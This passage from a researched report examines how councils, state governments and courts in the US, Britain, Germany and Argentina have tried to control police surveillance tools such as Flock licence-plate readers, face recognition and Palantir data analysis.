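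Surveillance software can also gain new features after a council approves it. Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Ars Technica that police can now search Flock Safety's plate-reader network for keywords and people, according to TechSpot (2026). A council that approved the cameras to find stolen cars may never have considered such searches. Unless the ordinance requires another vote for new features, the original approval covers them.

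### Approval and reporting in practice

San Diego passed its ordinance in 2022 and set up a Privacy Advisory Board of residents to review proposals. The law also required council approval within a year for every surveillance tool that departments already owned. Departments listed several hundred, so the council extended the deadline and later narrowed the law. When the police asked in 2023 for a network of cameras and plate readers on the city's streetlights, the board recommended against it, but the council approved it.

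Three years later, in November 2026, the council reversed its decision and voted unanimously to shut off the plate readers, according to *San Diego Ends Flock Contract* (2026) on DeFlock The USA, a site that campaigns against the cameras. A later article on the site, *San Diego Pulls the Plug on 500 License Plate Cameras* (2026), reports that the network had about 500 cameras. The board's objections had been on record throughout, but between the two votes plate readers had become a national controversy.

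New York City's Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act of 2020 requires the police department to publish an impact and use policy for each surveillance technology and take public comments, but it gives the City Council no vote on whether the police may use the technology. Unlike most such ordinances, it provides for an outside auditor, the city's inspector general for the police, who must check compliance every year.

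The first of those reviews, in November 2022, found that the department had published 36 policies and had largely complied with the text of the law. The inspector general criticized how little the policies contained. Many used the same stock language about who could see the data. The department had grouped related technologies under a single policy, which let it add a new product without a new round of notice and comment. It also interpreted the duty to disclose unequal effects on different groups as applying to the policy document, not the technology. The review made 15 recommendations, and the department rejected most of them. It also kept grouping technologies, and when it introduced a robot dog in 2023, it amended an existing policy on cameras. In 2025 the council changed the act to require more specific policies and the names of outside bodies that receive data.

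The POST Act therefore passes the first of the four tests and, on a literal reading, the second. It is much harder to find a technology that the police used less because of the Act. Disclosure did give lawyers and journalists a list of the technologies the department owns, which they previously had to obtain through individual lawsuits.

The first difficulty with Seattle's 2017 ordinance was knowing what it covered. Young, Katell and Krafft (2019), in *Municipal surveillance regulation and algorithmic accountability*, studied how city staff carried it out and found notable cases in which employees did not recognise that the tools they were describing relied on algorithms or machine learning. If an impact report doesn't mention a matching algorithm, the council won't know to ask about its error rate.

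Annual reports have the same weakness as New Orleans' quarterly ones, because they are written by the people who might have broken the rule. A council can catch a breach only if it can check the report against something else, such as an automatic software log that an outsider can read. Plate readers keep such logs, which proved very important.

Councils approve nearly everything, partly because police can cite a solved case and offer grant money while the harm is still hypothetical. The ordinance also leaves the council with an all-or-nothing decision when it knows least about how officers will use the tool. Oakland has had one of the strictest ordinances in the country since 2018, with a standing privacy commission, but its council still approved a plate-reader contract with Flock in December 2025.

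### Milwaukee: a hearing without a vote

Milwaukee's Fire and Police Commission, a civilian board, used to set policy for the police department. Wisconsin's Republican-controlled legislature took that power away in 2023. So when the police wanted permanent access to face recognition software, the commission could hold a hearing on the request but could not decide it.

The department had already been using face recognition for years when it proposed a deal with Biometrica, a data company that offered access to the technology in return for 2.5 million jail and booking photographs. Residents turned up for months to oppose the deal. The ACLU of Wisconsin asked for records of past use, waited five months, threatened to sue, and learned that the department did not track face recognition requests in individual investigations. A search of city email for the phrase "facial recognition" returned 196,688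 messages from 2020 to 2025. The ACLU then narrowed its request to 16 cases that the police had presented to city commissions as successes. In a handful of them, the police reports did not mention the software.

Wisconsin Examiner's *Public outcry over facial recognition technology leads Milwaukee police to ban it* describes the February 2026 hearing, which drew more than 60 residents and hours of testimony. Chief Jeffrey Norman told the commissioners that he was "slow walking" the policy on face recognition to gather as much input as possible. Under questioning from Commissioner Krissie Fung, police leaders then revealed that officers had kept using the software while the policy was still a draft. Some members of the city's Common Council had apparently seen a version, which Fung called a "draft of a draft of a draft", but the commission had not. The department's log of its searches went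 back only to 2024.

The commission took no formal action. Less than 24 hours later, Norman announced a directive banning all members of the department from using face recognition and dropped the effort to buy permanent access. His chief of staff said that the department still believed the technology was useful but that "public trust is far more valuable". The police union said it was "deeply concerned and disappointed".

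The commission won largely through publicity. Its only remaining power was to make a police chief answer questions in public, and one of the answers was damaging enough to bring about the result. But the hearing might have ended differently a year earlier. It took place during a federal immigration crackdown in neighbouring Minnesota, where agents had killed two people and were photographing protesters. Many of those who testified feared what federal agencies would do with Milwaukee's data, and the department's statement mentioned "national circumstances".

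The ban was meant to last only until the department finished its policy. It was still in force later in 2026, when Blake reported on court cases arising from earlier searches. Norman or a successor can lift it without a vote, so it is weaker on the fourth test than even a repealable city ordinance.

### How a local camera joins a national network

The biggest test of local control has involved Flock Safety, an Atlanta company whose cameras record each passing car's plate, make, model and colour, as well as dents and bumper stickers. Flock said in August 2026 that more than 5,000 communities used its products. Police departments can give other agencies access to their cameras, and Flock's "National Lookup" lets officers search cameras across the country.

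Letting outside officers search a town's cameras undermines local approval, because the council's use policy does not bind them. The council in Hutto, Texas, gave this as its reason for dropping Flock in September 2026.

The Texas Department of Public Safety, the state police, runs its own Flock network of at least 940 cameras. Runnels's (2026) analysis for the Texas Tribune, *DPS will continue its vast Flock camera network in Texas*, found that officers searched the network about 615,000 times in June 2026, or once every four seconds. Of the 3,075 agencies that searched it, 2,679 were outside Texas, and these ran 48% of the searches. Some of these out-of-state searches came from officers in Florida and Georgia who were searching every Flock network in the country at once.

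In July the department had told the Tribune that only agencies with a signed agreement could use its data. At that point 206 agencies had signed. More than nine in ten of the agencies that searched the network in June therefore had no signed agreement, and the software did not block them. After the Tribune asked about this, the department said it would limit access.

More than 58,000 of the June searches, about 9%, were for traffic infractions, including running stop signs and following too closely. Residents who were told that the cameras would catch car thieves might not expect this use. Only 111 searches, about one in 5,500, listed immigration-related reasons, such as an "ICE deportation warrant". The true number could be higher, because the person searching supplies the reason and can write something vaguer.

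### What turned councils against the cameras

Plate-reader systems log each search with the agency, time and stated reason, and in many states these logs are public records. In May 2025 the news site 404 Media used logs released by the police in Danville, Illinois, to show that local officers around the country were running searches for federal immigration enforcement. Residents elsewhere began requesting their own towns' logs. In Pflugerville, Texas, records requests exposed searches by outside agencies, and the city later dropped Flock.

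Flock's system looked worse than many other police tools partly because it recorded its users' behaviour and others did not.

The logs also exposed misuse by individual officers. *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (Ingraham, 2026), from the libertarian law firm Institute for Justice, had catalogued more than 100 incidents of automated licence-plate reader (ALPR) abuse by August 2026, including stalking of romantic partners, wrongful stops and use by people outside law enforcement. In Florida, police arrested two officers for allegedly misusing Flock. An internal investigation at the University of Georgia's police department found that an IT employee had run 85 unauthorised searches, some about a hit-and-run involving his wife. He had access because he administered the system, but he had no authority to investigate.

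An audit in Hall County, Georgia, gives a rough idea of how common misuse is. ABC News' *Flock Safety cuts 28% of workforce, vows new safeguards* (2026) reported that the sheriff's office reviewed 758 searches and flagged 85, or 11%, for further scrutiny. Some of the 85 turned out to be legitimate, including searches in homicide investigations, so the rate of misuse there is lower than 11%. The hundred known cases are a tiny share of all searches, which number hundreds of thousands a month in Texas alone, but most agencies have not reviewed their logs.

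Two stories did particular damage because they alarmed opposite sides of American politics. A Texas sheriff's office searched the network for a woman who had had an abortion, and federal agents used the cameras to identify people who attended a gun show. Catherine Crump, a law professor at Berkeley, cited both when she told Ars Technica why concern had spread beyond privacy advocates. Critics came to include the Institute for Justice, the ACLU, many left-leaning city councils, and Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who opened an investigation into Flock's data practices. *Florida puts license plate cameras on the clock* (Saunders, 2026) reported that both Republicans and Democrats in Florida called for wider restrictions.

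Campaigns against automated license plate readers (ALPRs) had already succeeded in less conservative places. *Local Communities Are Winning Against ALPR Surveillance* (Hamid, 2025), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, reviews successful campaigns in Austin, Cambridge in Massachusetts, and Eugene in Oregon, and lists a motivated champion on the city council as one thing they had in common.

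### Texas and Florida step in

Two Republican governors then acted within days of each other, by different routes.

In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott ordered state agencies on 27 August 2026 to stop paying for Flock cameras. The money came from the Motor Vehicle Crime Prevention Authority, which had helped state and local agencies install at least 3,200 of them since 2023. Legislators had funded the authority with an extra $1 on car insurance policies to fight the theft of catalytic converters, and told the Texas Tribune that nobody had discussed plate readers before the unanimous vote. Abbott gave the order as the newspaper was preparing to publish an investigation of the grants, which totalled at least $30 million, according to *Abbott blocks state agencies from spending money on Flock cameras* (Runnels, 2026).

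Local forces reacted quickly. Hewitt ended its contract, citing the lost funding. The sheriff of Stephens County cancelled cameras that had not yet been installed, and Plano disabled its own. But the state police kept their existing cameras, nearly 1,200 of which the same authority was paying for under a $15.9 million contract. Abbott's order cut off money for local cameras, over which residents had some say, but left a statewide network running that no city council can vote on.

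Florida restricted police plate readers through its ownership of the roads. At the end of August, its transportation department revoked the permits for plate readers on state land beside highways (Miller and Schreiner, *FDOT revokes permits for Flock cameras installed on state land*, 2026). Police agencies had 30 days to remove them (Police1, *Fla. bans ALPRs installed by local law enforcement from all state roads*, 2026). Officials cited privacy, reports of misuse and how quickly the technology had spread (FOX 13 Tampa Bay, *Flock cameras must be pulled from Florida state roads within 30 days*, 2026).

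The state's decision required no new statute and no finding that any particular force had done wrong. It applied only to cameras on state land, but many of the useful spots are on state highways. Within a day or so, four counties around Tallahassee suspended their programmes (Davanzo, 2026, *Leon, Wakulla, Franklin, and Liberty counties suspend license plate reader programs*). Panama City and Live Oak cancelled their contracts in September, citing the decision.

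### Counting the withdrawals

Two groups that oppose plate-reader cameras keep lists of local governments that have withdrawn from contracts for them. The Institute for Justice (2026) counted 284 that had cancelled or declined to renew a contract between the start of 2025 and 22 October 2026. Its count leaves out places that only paused their cameras or switched to another company. The *Flock Termination Tracker* also includes suspensions. It is kept by Secure Justice, an Oakland group led by Brian Hofer, a former chair of the city's privacy commission. In August the tracker listed 214 withdrawals since 2021. Ninety of them came that month, four times as many as in July.

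No newer total seems to exist. On 2 December WSB-TV's *Flock lays off 391 employees after nearly 300 agencies cancel* (2026) still gave the Institute's figure as more than 280, which is probably the October count rounded down. San Diego voted afterwards and would be the biggest city added so far. The total may not be exact, because the list includes Newburgh, New York, twice and counts Milwaukee County for removing cameras from its parks.

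The Institute gives the date, outcome and reason for each withdrawal. These are the outcomes for the 89 most recent entries, from September and October 2026.

| Outcome | Entries |
| --- | --- |
| Contract ended early | 61 |
| Contract left to expire | 19 |
| Money removed from the budget | 7 |
| Cancelled before the cameras went up | 2 |

All 89 entries on the list concern Flock, although the list covers every manufacturer. About 50 record a vote, and 21 of those votes were unanimous. The closest was 4–3, in Avon, Colorado. In 22 cases the police chief, the sheriff or the department announced the decision, sometimes plainly to pre-empt public opposition. The police in Tewksbury, Massachusetts, said it had "become clear" that the cameras lacked the community support they needed.

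Flock spokesperson Courtney Terlecki said in August that new city partnerships in 2026 had outpaced non-renewals by about ten to one, but the company didn't say how many new customers it had. The ratio is hard to reconcile with the cancellation lists. Hofer had counted 165 cancellations in not quite eight months of 2026, and ten times that would be 1,650 new cities, a third of all the communities that use Flock. Flock may be counting only contracts that expired without renewal. That would exclude contracts that cities ended early, which make up two thirds of the recent entries above.

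By December, Flock had laid off 391 people, about 28% of its staff, after what the Associated Press described as slower-than-expected growth. *Flock is laying off 28% of its staff* (Primack, 2026) reports that voluntary departures in October had already cut a workforce of about 1,600 by 18%. Investors had valued the company at $8.4 billion in April. Flock was still growing and may well have more customers than it had in January, but a company that signs ten cities for each one it loses does not usually lay off more than a quarter of its staff.

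The 284 withdrawals amount to less than 6% of the 5,000 communities, and they seem to have slowed. Secure Justice counted 90 in August, while the Institute's list has at least 59 for September and 30 for the first three weeks of October, though the two lists cover slightly different things.

### Why cancelling worked

Only about two dozen surveillance ordinances exist in the whole country, so at least 250 of the 284 governments must have withdrawn by using ordinary powers over contracts and budgets. Councils could stop paying without having to define surveillance technology or prove that an officer had broken a rule.

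Contract expiry dates helped, but less than one might expect, because many cities ended their contracts early. Midland, Texas, had to give Flock 60 days' notice, and Manvel 30. A council that can leave a contract this easily can reconsider it at any time, whereas an ordinance gives it that chance only if somebody uses the annual report to force a vote.

Having a single company to oppose also helped Flock's critics. A resident in Wisconsin could read about an officer's arrest in Florida and know that the same kind of camera stood on her own street. Face recognition is harder to oppose because it may be a feature inside a video program, a search run as a favour by the state police or an app on a detective's phone. Flock's conduct also became an issue. Maries County, Missouri, ended its contract after company officials failed to turn up to a meeting, and the police chief in Menasha, Wisconsin,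 told the council that Flock's dealings with other towns had "greatly diminished" his trust in it.

Anyone on the street can also see whether a camera is still there, which makes the second test, whether the rule is obeyed, unusually easy to check. At least seven of the recent entries mention officials covering the cameras, often with bags, until the company took them down. Lincoln Park, Michigan, covered its cameras while the council was still deciding.

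Finally, many police forces gave up little by cancelling. The sheriff's office in Madison County, Georgia, said the costs outweighed the benefits. Itasca County, Minnesota, called the cameras "easy money to cut", and a police sergeant in Greenport, New York, said they did not fit the village's operational needs. Face recognition bans show the same pattern, lasting longest where police care least about the technology. Flock says its cameras help officers solve serious crimes, recover stolen cars and find missing people, and some of the departments that cancelled agreed the cameras were useful. None of the recent entries includes an estimate of how many cases the town expected to lose.

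Each withdrawal also makes others more likely, because a town pays for its own cameras but can search everyone's. In a hypothetical county where ten towns each install 20 cameras and share them, each town pays for 20 and can search 200. If five towns leave, the others pay the same price to search 100. Richmond, Virginia, announced in October that it would not renew its contract because the tool was "less useful" now that other local governments had stopped using it. Neighbouring Henrico County had voted to leave the same month.

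### What the cancellations left in place

For the same reason, one town can do only so much for its residents. A town that leaves the ten-town network removes a tenth of the cameras, but the other 180 can still record its residents as they drive to work. The city of Newburgh ended its contract, but the surrounding town of Newburgh kept its cameras. In Texas, drivers in the cities that cancelled can still pass state police cameras, whose records thousands of agencies were searching in June.

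Some cameras kept running after the contract ended. Hughes (2026) reports in *Flock Won't Take No For An Answer* that police departments have had to unplug or remove cameras when Flock ignored requests to take them down. In these cases the police complied with the council's decision but the supplier did not, and an ordinance aimed at police conduct would not catch that failure. Other cameras are still running legitimately under existing contracts. Richmond's contract runs until July 2027, and Blaine County, Idaho, is letting its contract expire in March 2027, so both count as withdrawals even though their agreements are still in force. Manitowoc, Wisconsin, had its cameras deactivated immediately, although its contract also runs into 2027.

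Cities that drop Flock can buy cameras from another company. Stanley (2026), writing for the ACLU in *Beware of Other License Plate Surveillance Companies Besides Flock*, warned that switching would not necessarily solve any of the problems that made people angry at Flock. Nobody has published a good count of the cities that have switched. The Institute for Justice reasonably excludes them from its list of cancellations, so the 284 can't be compared with the number that switched. Some councils have rejected the alternatives too. Englewood, Colorado, rejected a plan to replace Flock's cameras with ones from Axon, a company best known for Tasers and body cameras. Albany, California, voted against Motorola's readers three days before its Flock contract expired, and Princeton, Texas, turned down both Flock and Motorola.

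Cancelling a contract also doesn't retrieve data that other agencies have already obtained. An officer elsewhere who searched a town's cameras may have saved the results in a case file, and the town cannot recall them. South Windsor, Connecticut, did as much as it could by voting to remove its cameras and purge their data.

The backlash led Flock to make changes that apply to its remaining customers. It said it would cut its default data retention period from 30 days to seven, and it rewrote its terms to forbid customers from using the system to mislead, harass or stalk anyone. It also offered software that audits searches for signs of misuse, and in December it promised another safeguard within weeks without explaining how it would work.

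The shorter retention period is the most substantial of these changes. It cuts the default from 30 days of stored movements to seven, in far more places than have cancelled their contracts. A week is still long enough to show where somebody works, worships and sleeps, and an agency that wants a longer record can search every week and keep the results. Seven days is also only a default, which Flock could raise again. The new terms of use are a weaker constraint. Stalking a former partner was already a crime when officers did it, and the terms don't address searches for immigration or traffic enforcement that officers' own departments approve.

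Most of these limits are less than four months old, so the fourth test has hardly begun. Cancelling a contract doesn't prevent the next council from signing a new one, perhaps after a rise in car thefts or a persuasive sales visit. A few places have tried to make this harder. El Lago, Texas, began drafting a resolution to ban the cameras. El Paso's council voted unanimously to shut down the city's 150 cameras and to bar city officials from installing more without the council's approval. This gives the council the central power of a surveillance ordinance, but only over this technology.

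## Court challenges to whole surveillance programmes

Some claimants ask a court to rule on a whole surveillance programme instead of a single arrest. A court needs a legal claim before it can act, while a council can cancel a plate-reader contract just because residents dislike the cameras. But a court can bind a police force that has its council's full support. Police have lost most of the best-known challenges to whole programmes since 2018, though in Britain and Germany the tools still spread afterwards under better-drafted rules.

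### What the court decides

In most of Europe these claims rest on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. Scanning a face interferes with private life, so the state has to justify it. The police need a legal basis, and their rules must have "quality of law". According to CMS's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy*, a law firm's commentary, this means that people can find the rules and foresee their consequences, and that the rules are compatible with the rule of law. The interference must also be proportionate, meaning that the benefit justifies the intrusion and no milder measure would be enough.

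British cases have been decided mainly on foreseeability, which means judges ask whether the rules leave so much to individual officers that a decision could depend on what Lord Bingham, a senior judge, called "whim, caprice, malice or predilection". The more intrusive the power, the more precise the rules must be, but a very broad power can still pass. Suppose one force lets officers put cameras wherever they seem useful, while another lists 200 streets and requires a superintendent's signature. The second force may scan far more people, but its policy is the one likely to be upheld. Whether police should be scanning 200 streets at all is a question of proportionality, which a court considers only if the claimants raise it.

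American courts decide whether a police surveillance programme involves a "search" under the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches. If it does, the police normally need a warrant, which requires probable cause. Otherwise, the Constitution hardly restricts the programme, however large it is.

Courts also differ in the orders they can make. A British court can quash a police policy or declare it unlawful, but cannot strike down an Act of Parliament. Germany's Constitutional Court can void a statute, or leave it in force for some months on conditions the judges set. An American judge can issue an injunction against a programme or exclude evidence from a trial. Judges rarely check afterwards what the police are doing unless somebody sues again.

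### Bridges: who and where

Ed Bridges, who lives in Cardiff, believed that South Wales Police had scanned his face while he was Christmas shopping and again at a protest. He sought judicial review with the support of Liberty, a civil liberties group. The Law Gazette reported that he lost in the High Court in September 2019 and then won permission to appeal.

In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled for him, mainly because the force's documents left officers to decide whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. One watchlist category covered anyone about whom the police wanted intelligence, which could be almost anybody. The judges also found fault with the force's data protection assessment, and held that it had not done enough to find out whether the software made more mistakes with women or ethnic minorities.

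But the judges rejected Bridges's argument that the scanning was disproportionate, because they thought the effect on him was very small. They declared that the force had acted unlawfully, but left it free to resume once it had better documents. POST wrongly describes the judgment as one against covert use. South Wales Police had used the cameras openly.

Nani Jansen Reventlow, a human rights lawyer, predicted in the Berkman Klein Center's *UK Court Spurns Police in First Legal Test of Face Recognition* (2020) that other authorities would "think again before rolling out similar technologies". They mostly wrote better policies. The College of Policing issued national guidance, which advises setting the match threshold "with care", but no law specifies which threshold or software forces must use, according to Wilding and Boffey in *Live facial recognition cameras may become 'commonplace' as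 police use soars*. South Wales Police, which lost the case, resumed scanning, and Liberty's *Facial Recognition* lists the force's network of cameras for events such as Six Nations rugby matches among the past year's expansions.

### Thompson and Carlo: the rewritten policy in court

In May 2024 two people challenged the Metropolitan Police, London's main force. One was Shaun Thompson, whom the software had mistaken for his brother near London Bridge. According to Big Brother Watch, a campaign group, officers held him for more than 20 minutes, although he showed them several identity documents. The other was Silkie Carlo, the group's director, who said she stayed away from protests where the police used the cameras.

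The force changed its policy before any judge ruled on the suit. It promised a review, and the Commissioner accepted that parts of the existing policy were not "clearly expressed". The new version, adopted on 11 September 2024, removed watchlist categories that had covered victims, people "at risk of harm" and associates of people already on the list. Oswald, Jorgensen and colleagues, who research the use of AI in policing, link the change to a laboratory test of the software, but that test dates from 2023, so the lawsuit seems the more likely cause.

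The claimants then had to challenge the improved policy. Lord Justice Holgate and Mrs Justice Farbey upheld it in the High Court on 21 April 2026, in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*. Thompson and Carlo had accepted that police may use live facial recognition in principle, but argued that the policy still gave officers too much freedom over why, where and against whom to use it.

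Under the policy, police may set up the cameras only at crime or missing-person hotspots, at protective security operations such as major events, or where specific intelligence suggests that a wanted person will turn up. For hotspots, five categories of people may go on the watchlist, each tied to types of offence or to court orders. According to Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, the force identifies hotspots by laying a grid of hexagons over London, scoring each on three years of crime data, and selecting those in the top 25% of the local command's territory. Officers also draw on "operational experience". The claimants said that this phrase let officers fall back on hunches, but the judges took it to mean the force's collective knowledge.

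These rules are clear, as the court said, but also broad. A hexagon qualifies as a hotspot by ranking above its neighbours, so about a quarter of each command's territory would be a hotspot even if crime halved across London. The policy meets the foreseeability requirement because a person reading it can foresee that police may scan faces in a great many places.

Big Brother Watch said evidence from its expert, Professor Utley, showed that police could use the cameras across the vast majority of the city. The High Court refused to admit the reports because they dealt with the cameras' geographical reach and effectiveness, neither of which it thought helped to decide whether the policy was lawful. It also excluded or gave no weight to much of Carlo's testimony, because she had acted as an advocate and offered opinion rather than fact. Excluding the expert reports is defensible given the narrow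 claim. How much of London the rules cover would have mattered a great deal to an argument about proportionality, but the claimants had not made that argument.

### What the 2026 judgment left open

The judges did not decide whether scanning millions of people to find a few hundred is worth it, saying that whether this is effective policing was not a question for them. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, a public watchdog that intervened in the case, gave evidence that police identified on average 0.06% of the people on a watchlist. Oswald and colleagues put recent London watchlists at 10,000 to 17,000 names, so police would identify six to ten people per deployment.

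They also did not rule on discrimination in any depth. The Record quotes them as saying they heard "no developed or meaningful challenge on discrimination grounds", though there was evidence that could have supported one. The Metropolitan Police reported that eight of the ten people in its false alerts over the year to September 2025 were Black, and said that such imbalances were not statistically significant, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. Ten is a small sample, but by a standard test, eight out of ten would be surprising unless Black people made up at least 44% of the faces scanned, and they were about 13.5% of Londoners in the 2021 census. Police do use the cameras in areas with more Black residents, and a watchlist with many Black faces would produce more false alerts about Black passers-by even if the software were unbiased. A court would have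 needed the make-up of the crowds and the watchlists to separate these explanations, and the force deletes each watchlist after use.

The court also did not examine whether officers follow the policy. The claimants pointed to two watchlists of identical size at different locations, which suggested that police had reused a list instead of compiling one for each place. The judges agreed that coincidence did not easily explain this, but they drew no conclusion because the claimants had not properly pleaded the point. They also declined to consider permanent cameras, calling the subject "speculation", although the Croydon cameras had by then been running for about six months.

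Thompson said he would appeal, and Big Brother Watch began raising money for the appeal. No appeal judgment seems to have followed by December 2026. The force had already settled his separate claim for damages.

### British deployments since 2020

The following counts come from researchers for the Green Party group on the London Assembly, City Hall Greens, who used the force's published records.

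| Year | Events | Metropolitan Police deployments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | Force pauses use in February; Court of Appeal decides Bridges in August | 4 |
| 2021 | | 0 |
| 2022 | National guidance in place | 5 |
| 2023 | | 23 |
| 2024 | Thompson and Carlo sue in May; new policy in September | 180 |

The Bridges ruling may have prolonged London's two-year pause in police use of facial recognition, but it did not cause it. Computer Weekly's *Met Police ramps up facial recognition despite ongoing concerns* reports that the pause began six months before the judgment, as the pandemic was arriving. The article counts six deployments in 2022 rather than five.

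Use of the cameras has since grown nationally. Forces across England and Wales deployed them 63 times in 2023 and at least 256 times in 2024, Wilding and Boffey found. Leapwise, a policing consultancy, counted 10.3 million faces scanned in 2024 and the first nine months of 2025, compared with 3 million from 2015 to 2023 (Jacques, 2025, *Report calls for national police LFR coordination capability*). In London alone, police scanned 4.2 million faces in 2025, by Big Brother Watch's count, and 1.7 million in the first four months of 2026, according to Statewatch. At that rate, the 2026 total would be about a fifth higher than in 2025.

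In the months after the April 2026 judgment, the Metropolitan Police extended live facial recognition to uses that the judges had not considered. In May the force took the cameras to the "Unite the Kingdom" protest. Statewatch calls this the first use at a protest, but it can only have been London's first, since one of the two deployments that Bridges challenged was at a protest. In June the force announced fixed cameras for the West End and Soho. It had just finished a six-month pilot in Croydon, where more than 470,000 people passed the cameras and police made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). By October the plan included permanent cameras on Oxford Street, starting in December, according to Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026).

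Government money and better software also gave police reasons to expand facial recognition, regardless of the court's judgment. By 2025 at the latest, while the lawsuit was pending, the Metropolitan Police had applied for money to put fixed cameras in the West End. The Home Office has paid for ten vans and announced 40 more in January 2026, three months before the judgment. According to Jacques, false alerts outnumbered true ones in every year from 2017 to 2020, whereas in the first nine months of 2025 forces recorded 1,898 true alerts and 13 false ones.

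Weak results have not always slowed the expansion of live facial recognition either. Rail police in London spent £320,000 scanning more than 500,000 faces, which led directly to one false match and no arrests (Liang, 2026, *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*).

The 2026 judgment does not cover some of the expansion, because the court ruled on only one police force's policy. On 8 October 2026 the Home Office published a policy that lets its immigration officers use live facial recognition for administrative breaches of immigration rules as well as crimes. The policy restricts watchlists and forbids officers from taking enforcement action based on an alert alone, according to The Dispute Index's *Home Office defends immigration facial recognition; groups object* (2026). Anyone who wanted to challenge those rules as too vague would have to bring a new case. The government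 has promised a statute on police facial recognition.

### Germany: how serious must the danger be?

German judges have gone further than British ones by ruling on how serious a danger must be before police may use a tool. A law in Hesse let police search their linked databases through hessenDATA, a platform that runs on software from the American company Palantir. Hamburg had passed a similar law but had not yet used it. The Society for Civil Rights (GFF), a Berlin group that brings test cases, organised constitutional complaints against both laws. In Germany, people can challenge a surveillance law directly if it is likely to affect them, since they may never find out that police have analysed their data.

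The Federal Constitutional Court ruled for the complainants on 16 February 2023. The judges reasoned that when police collect data for one inquiry, such as a witness's phone number in a burglary case, using it in another is a new intrusion that needs its own justification. Automated analysis intrudes further because it can produce knowledge about a person that no single file contained.

The severity of the intrusion depends on how much data the software uses, whose data it is, and what the software may do with it. Looking up a known suspect's cars is fairly mild, while using self-learning software to search everybody's records for patterns and rate how dangerous people are is extreme. A law may allow serious intrusions only against a sufficiently specific danger to something as important as life, limb or liberty. The Hesse and Hamburg laws allowed police to analyse data to prevent listed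 offences before any specific danger had appeared, and put few limits on the data or the method.

The court voided Hamburg's provision and gave Hesse until 30 September 2023 to replace its own, imposing stricter conditions in the meantime. The ruling limited what a parliament could authorise, whereas the British judges had examined only how clearly a police force had set out its plans in writing.

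But the ruling also left legislators a way to keep the software, because a law that restricts the data and methods can set a lower threshold for using it. Hesse rewrote its law that summer, and its police kept the platform. The court's standard still applies, but more states have since passed such laws. Bavaria authorised a Palantir-based system in 2024, and Baden-Württemberg passed a law allowing automated data analysis in 2025. The GFF has challenged Hesse's new law and, in July 2025, Bavaria's, arguing among other things that police may still analyse data about people who are not suspected of anything. It had filed a complaint against North Rhine-Westphalia's law in 2022, before the ruling.

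### Buenos Aires: a court looks at the records

Buenos Aires began using live facial recognition in 2019 to find fugitives, comparing passers-by with a national register of about 40,000 wanted people. Because of errors in the register, police soon detained the wrong people, including Guillermo Ibarrola, whom they held for six days over a robbery in another city. The Argentine Computer Law Observatory (ODIA), a digital rights group, challenged the system in court.

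Judge Roberto Gallardo ordered an inspection of the records, which neither the British nor the German judges had done. It showed that the city's security ministry had requested biometric data from the national identity registry on more than seven million people, including politicians, journalists and human rights activists. That was about 175 times the number of names on the fugitive list. The city denied any misuse. Gallardo suspended the system in April 2022, and in September another judge, Elena Liberatori, ruled that the city had operated it unconstitutionally. The city had run the system without the oversight by a legislative commission and the ombudsman that its own law required.

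An appeals court upheld the ruling in April 2023 and barred the city from switching the system back on until the oversight bodies were working and someone had studied whether the software discriminated. Again, the ruling changed use less than it appears, because the city had already turned the cameras off in March 2020, when people began wearing masks during the pandemic. But it did stop the city from restarting a system it wanted to use. The case also exposed uses that a review of the written rules would have missed, since those rules allowed searches only for fugitives.

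### Location data and the Fourth Amendment

American courts long held that people have no constitutional privacy in information they hand to a company or in movements that anyone on the street could see. The Supreme Court made an exception in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), after the FBI obtained 127 days of Timothy Carpenter's phone location records, nearly 13,000 points, without a warrant. The justices held five to four that this was a search, because such records reveal a great deal about a person's life and phone users can hardly avoid creating them.

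A Baltimore case was an early test of how far that reasoning applied to cameras. For six months in 2020, the police had a contractor fly planes over the city, photographing about 90% of it every second in daylight. Each person appeared as a single dot. Analysts could trace a dot from a shooting back to a house, then identify the person using ground cameras and plate readers. In June 2021 the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit, which includes Maryland, ruled eight to seven that accessing this data was a search because it let police reconstruct all of a person's movements.

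By then the planes had been on the ground for almost eight months. The city had cancelled the contract in February 2021, after a change of mayor, and deleted most of the images. The judges decided the case anyway because police had kept some of the data. Since the city had acted before the court did, the ruling's main value was as a precedent for other cities in the circuit, such as Norfolk, Virginia.

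Norfolk has 176 Flock licence plate readers. Two residents, Lee Schmidt and Crystal Arrington, sued the city with the help of the Institute for Justice. Their filings showed that the cameras had recorded Schmidt's car 526 times in about four and a half months of 2025, or about four times a day. In *Schmidt v Norfolk* (2026), the federal district court ruled for the city on 27 January without a trial. The judge found no violation because the cameras do not capture the whole of a person's movements, according to the Policing Project's *Amicus Brief in Schmidt v. City of Norfolk*.

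Flock Safety said in *Federal court in Norfolk, VA upholds constitutionality of license plate recognition technology* (2026) that more than 30 state and federal courts had likewise found that using fixed plate readers is not a search. That is the vendor's count, but the distinction it draws is reasonable, because a plate reader photographs a car at one spot while a plane follows it from door to door. Each camera a city installs, however, narrows that difference. Four sightings a day may already be enough to show where someone works and sleeps, and no court has told police how many cameras would be too many.

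The residents appealed to the Fourth Circuit, the court that had ruled against Baltimore. Their lawyers filed the *Opening Brief of Appellants* (Soyfer and Frommer, 2026) on 13 April. A week later, the Policing Project, a research centre at New York University, urged the judges to treat Norfolk's use of the cameras as a search. The court does not seem to have ruled by December 2026.

In the meantime, the Supreme Court decided *Chatrie v. United States* on 29 June 2026. Police investigating a bank robbery in Virginia had no suspect, so they used a geofence warrant. Scientific American's *The Supreme Court just limited police access to your phone's location trail* explains that police draw a boundary around a place and a period of time, and a company must hand over records of the devices it tracked there. Google's data led police to Okello Chatrie. The Court held, six to three, that obtaining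 his location history was a search. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that phone users do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Justice Samuel Alito dissented, arguing that Chatrie had no expectation of privacy in his location history.

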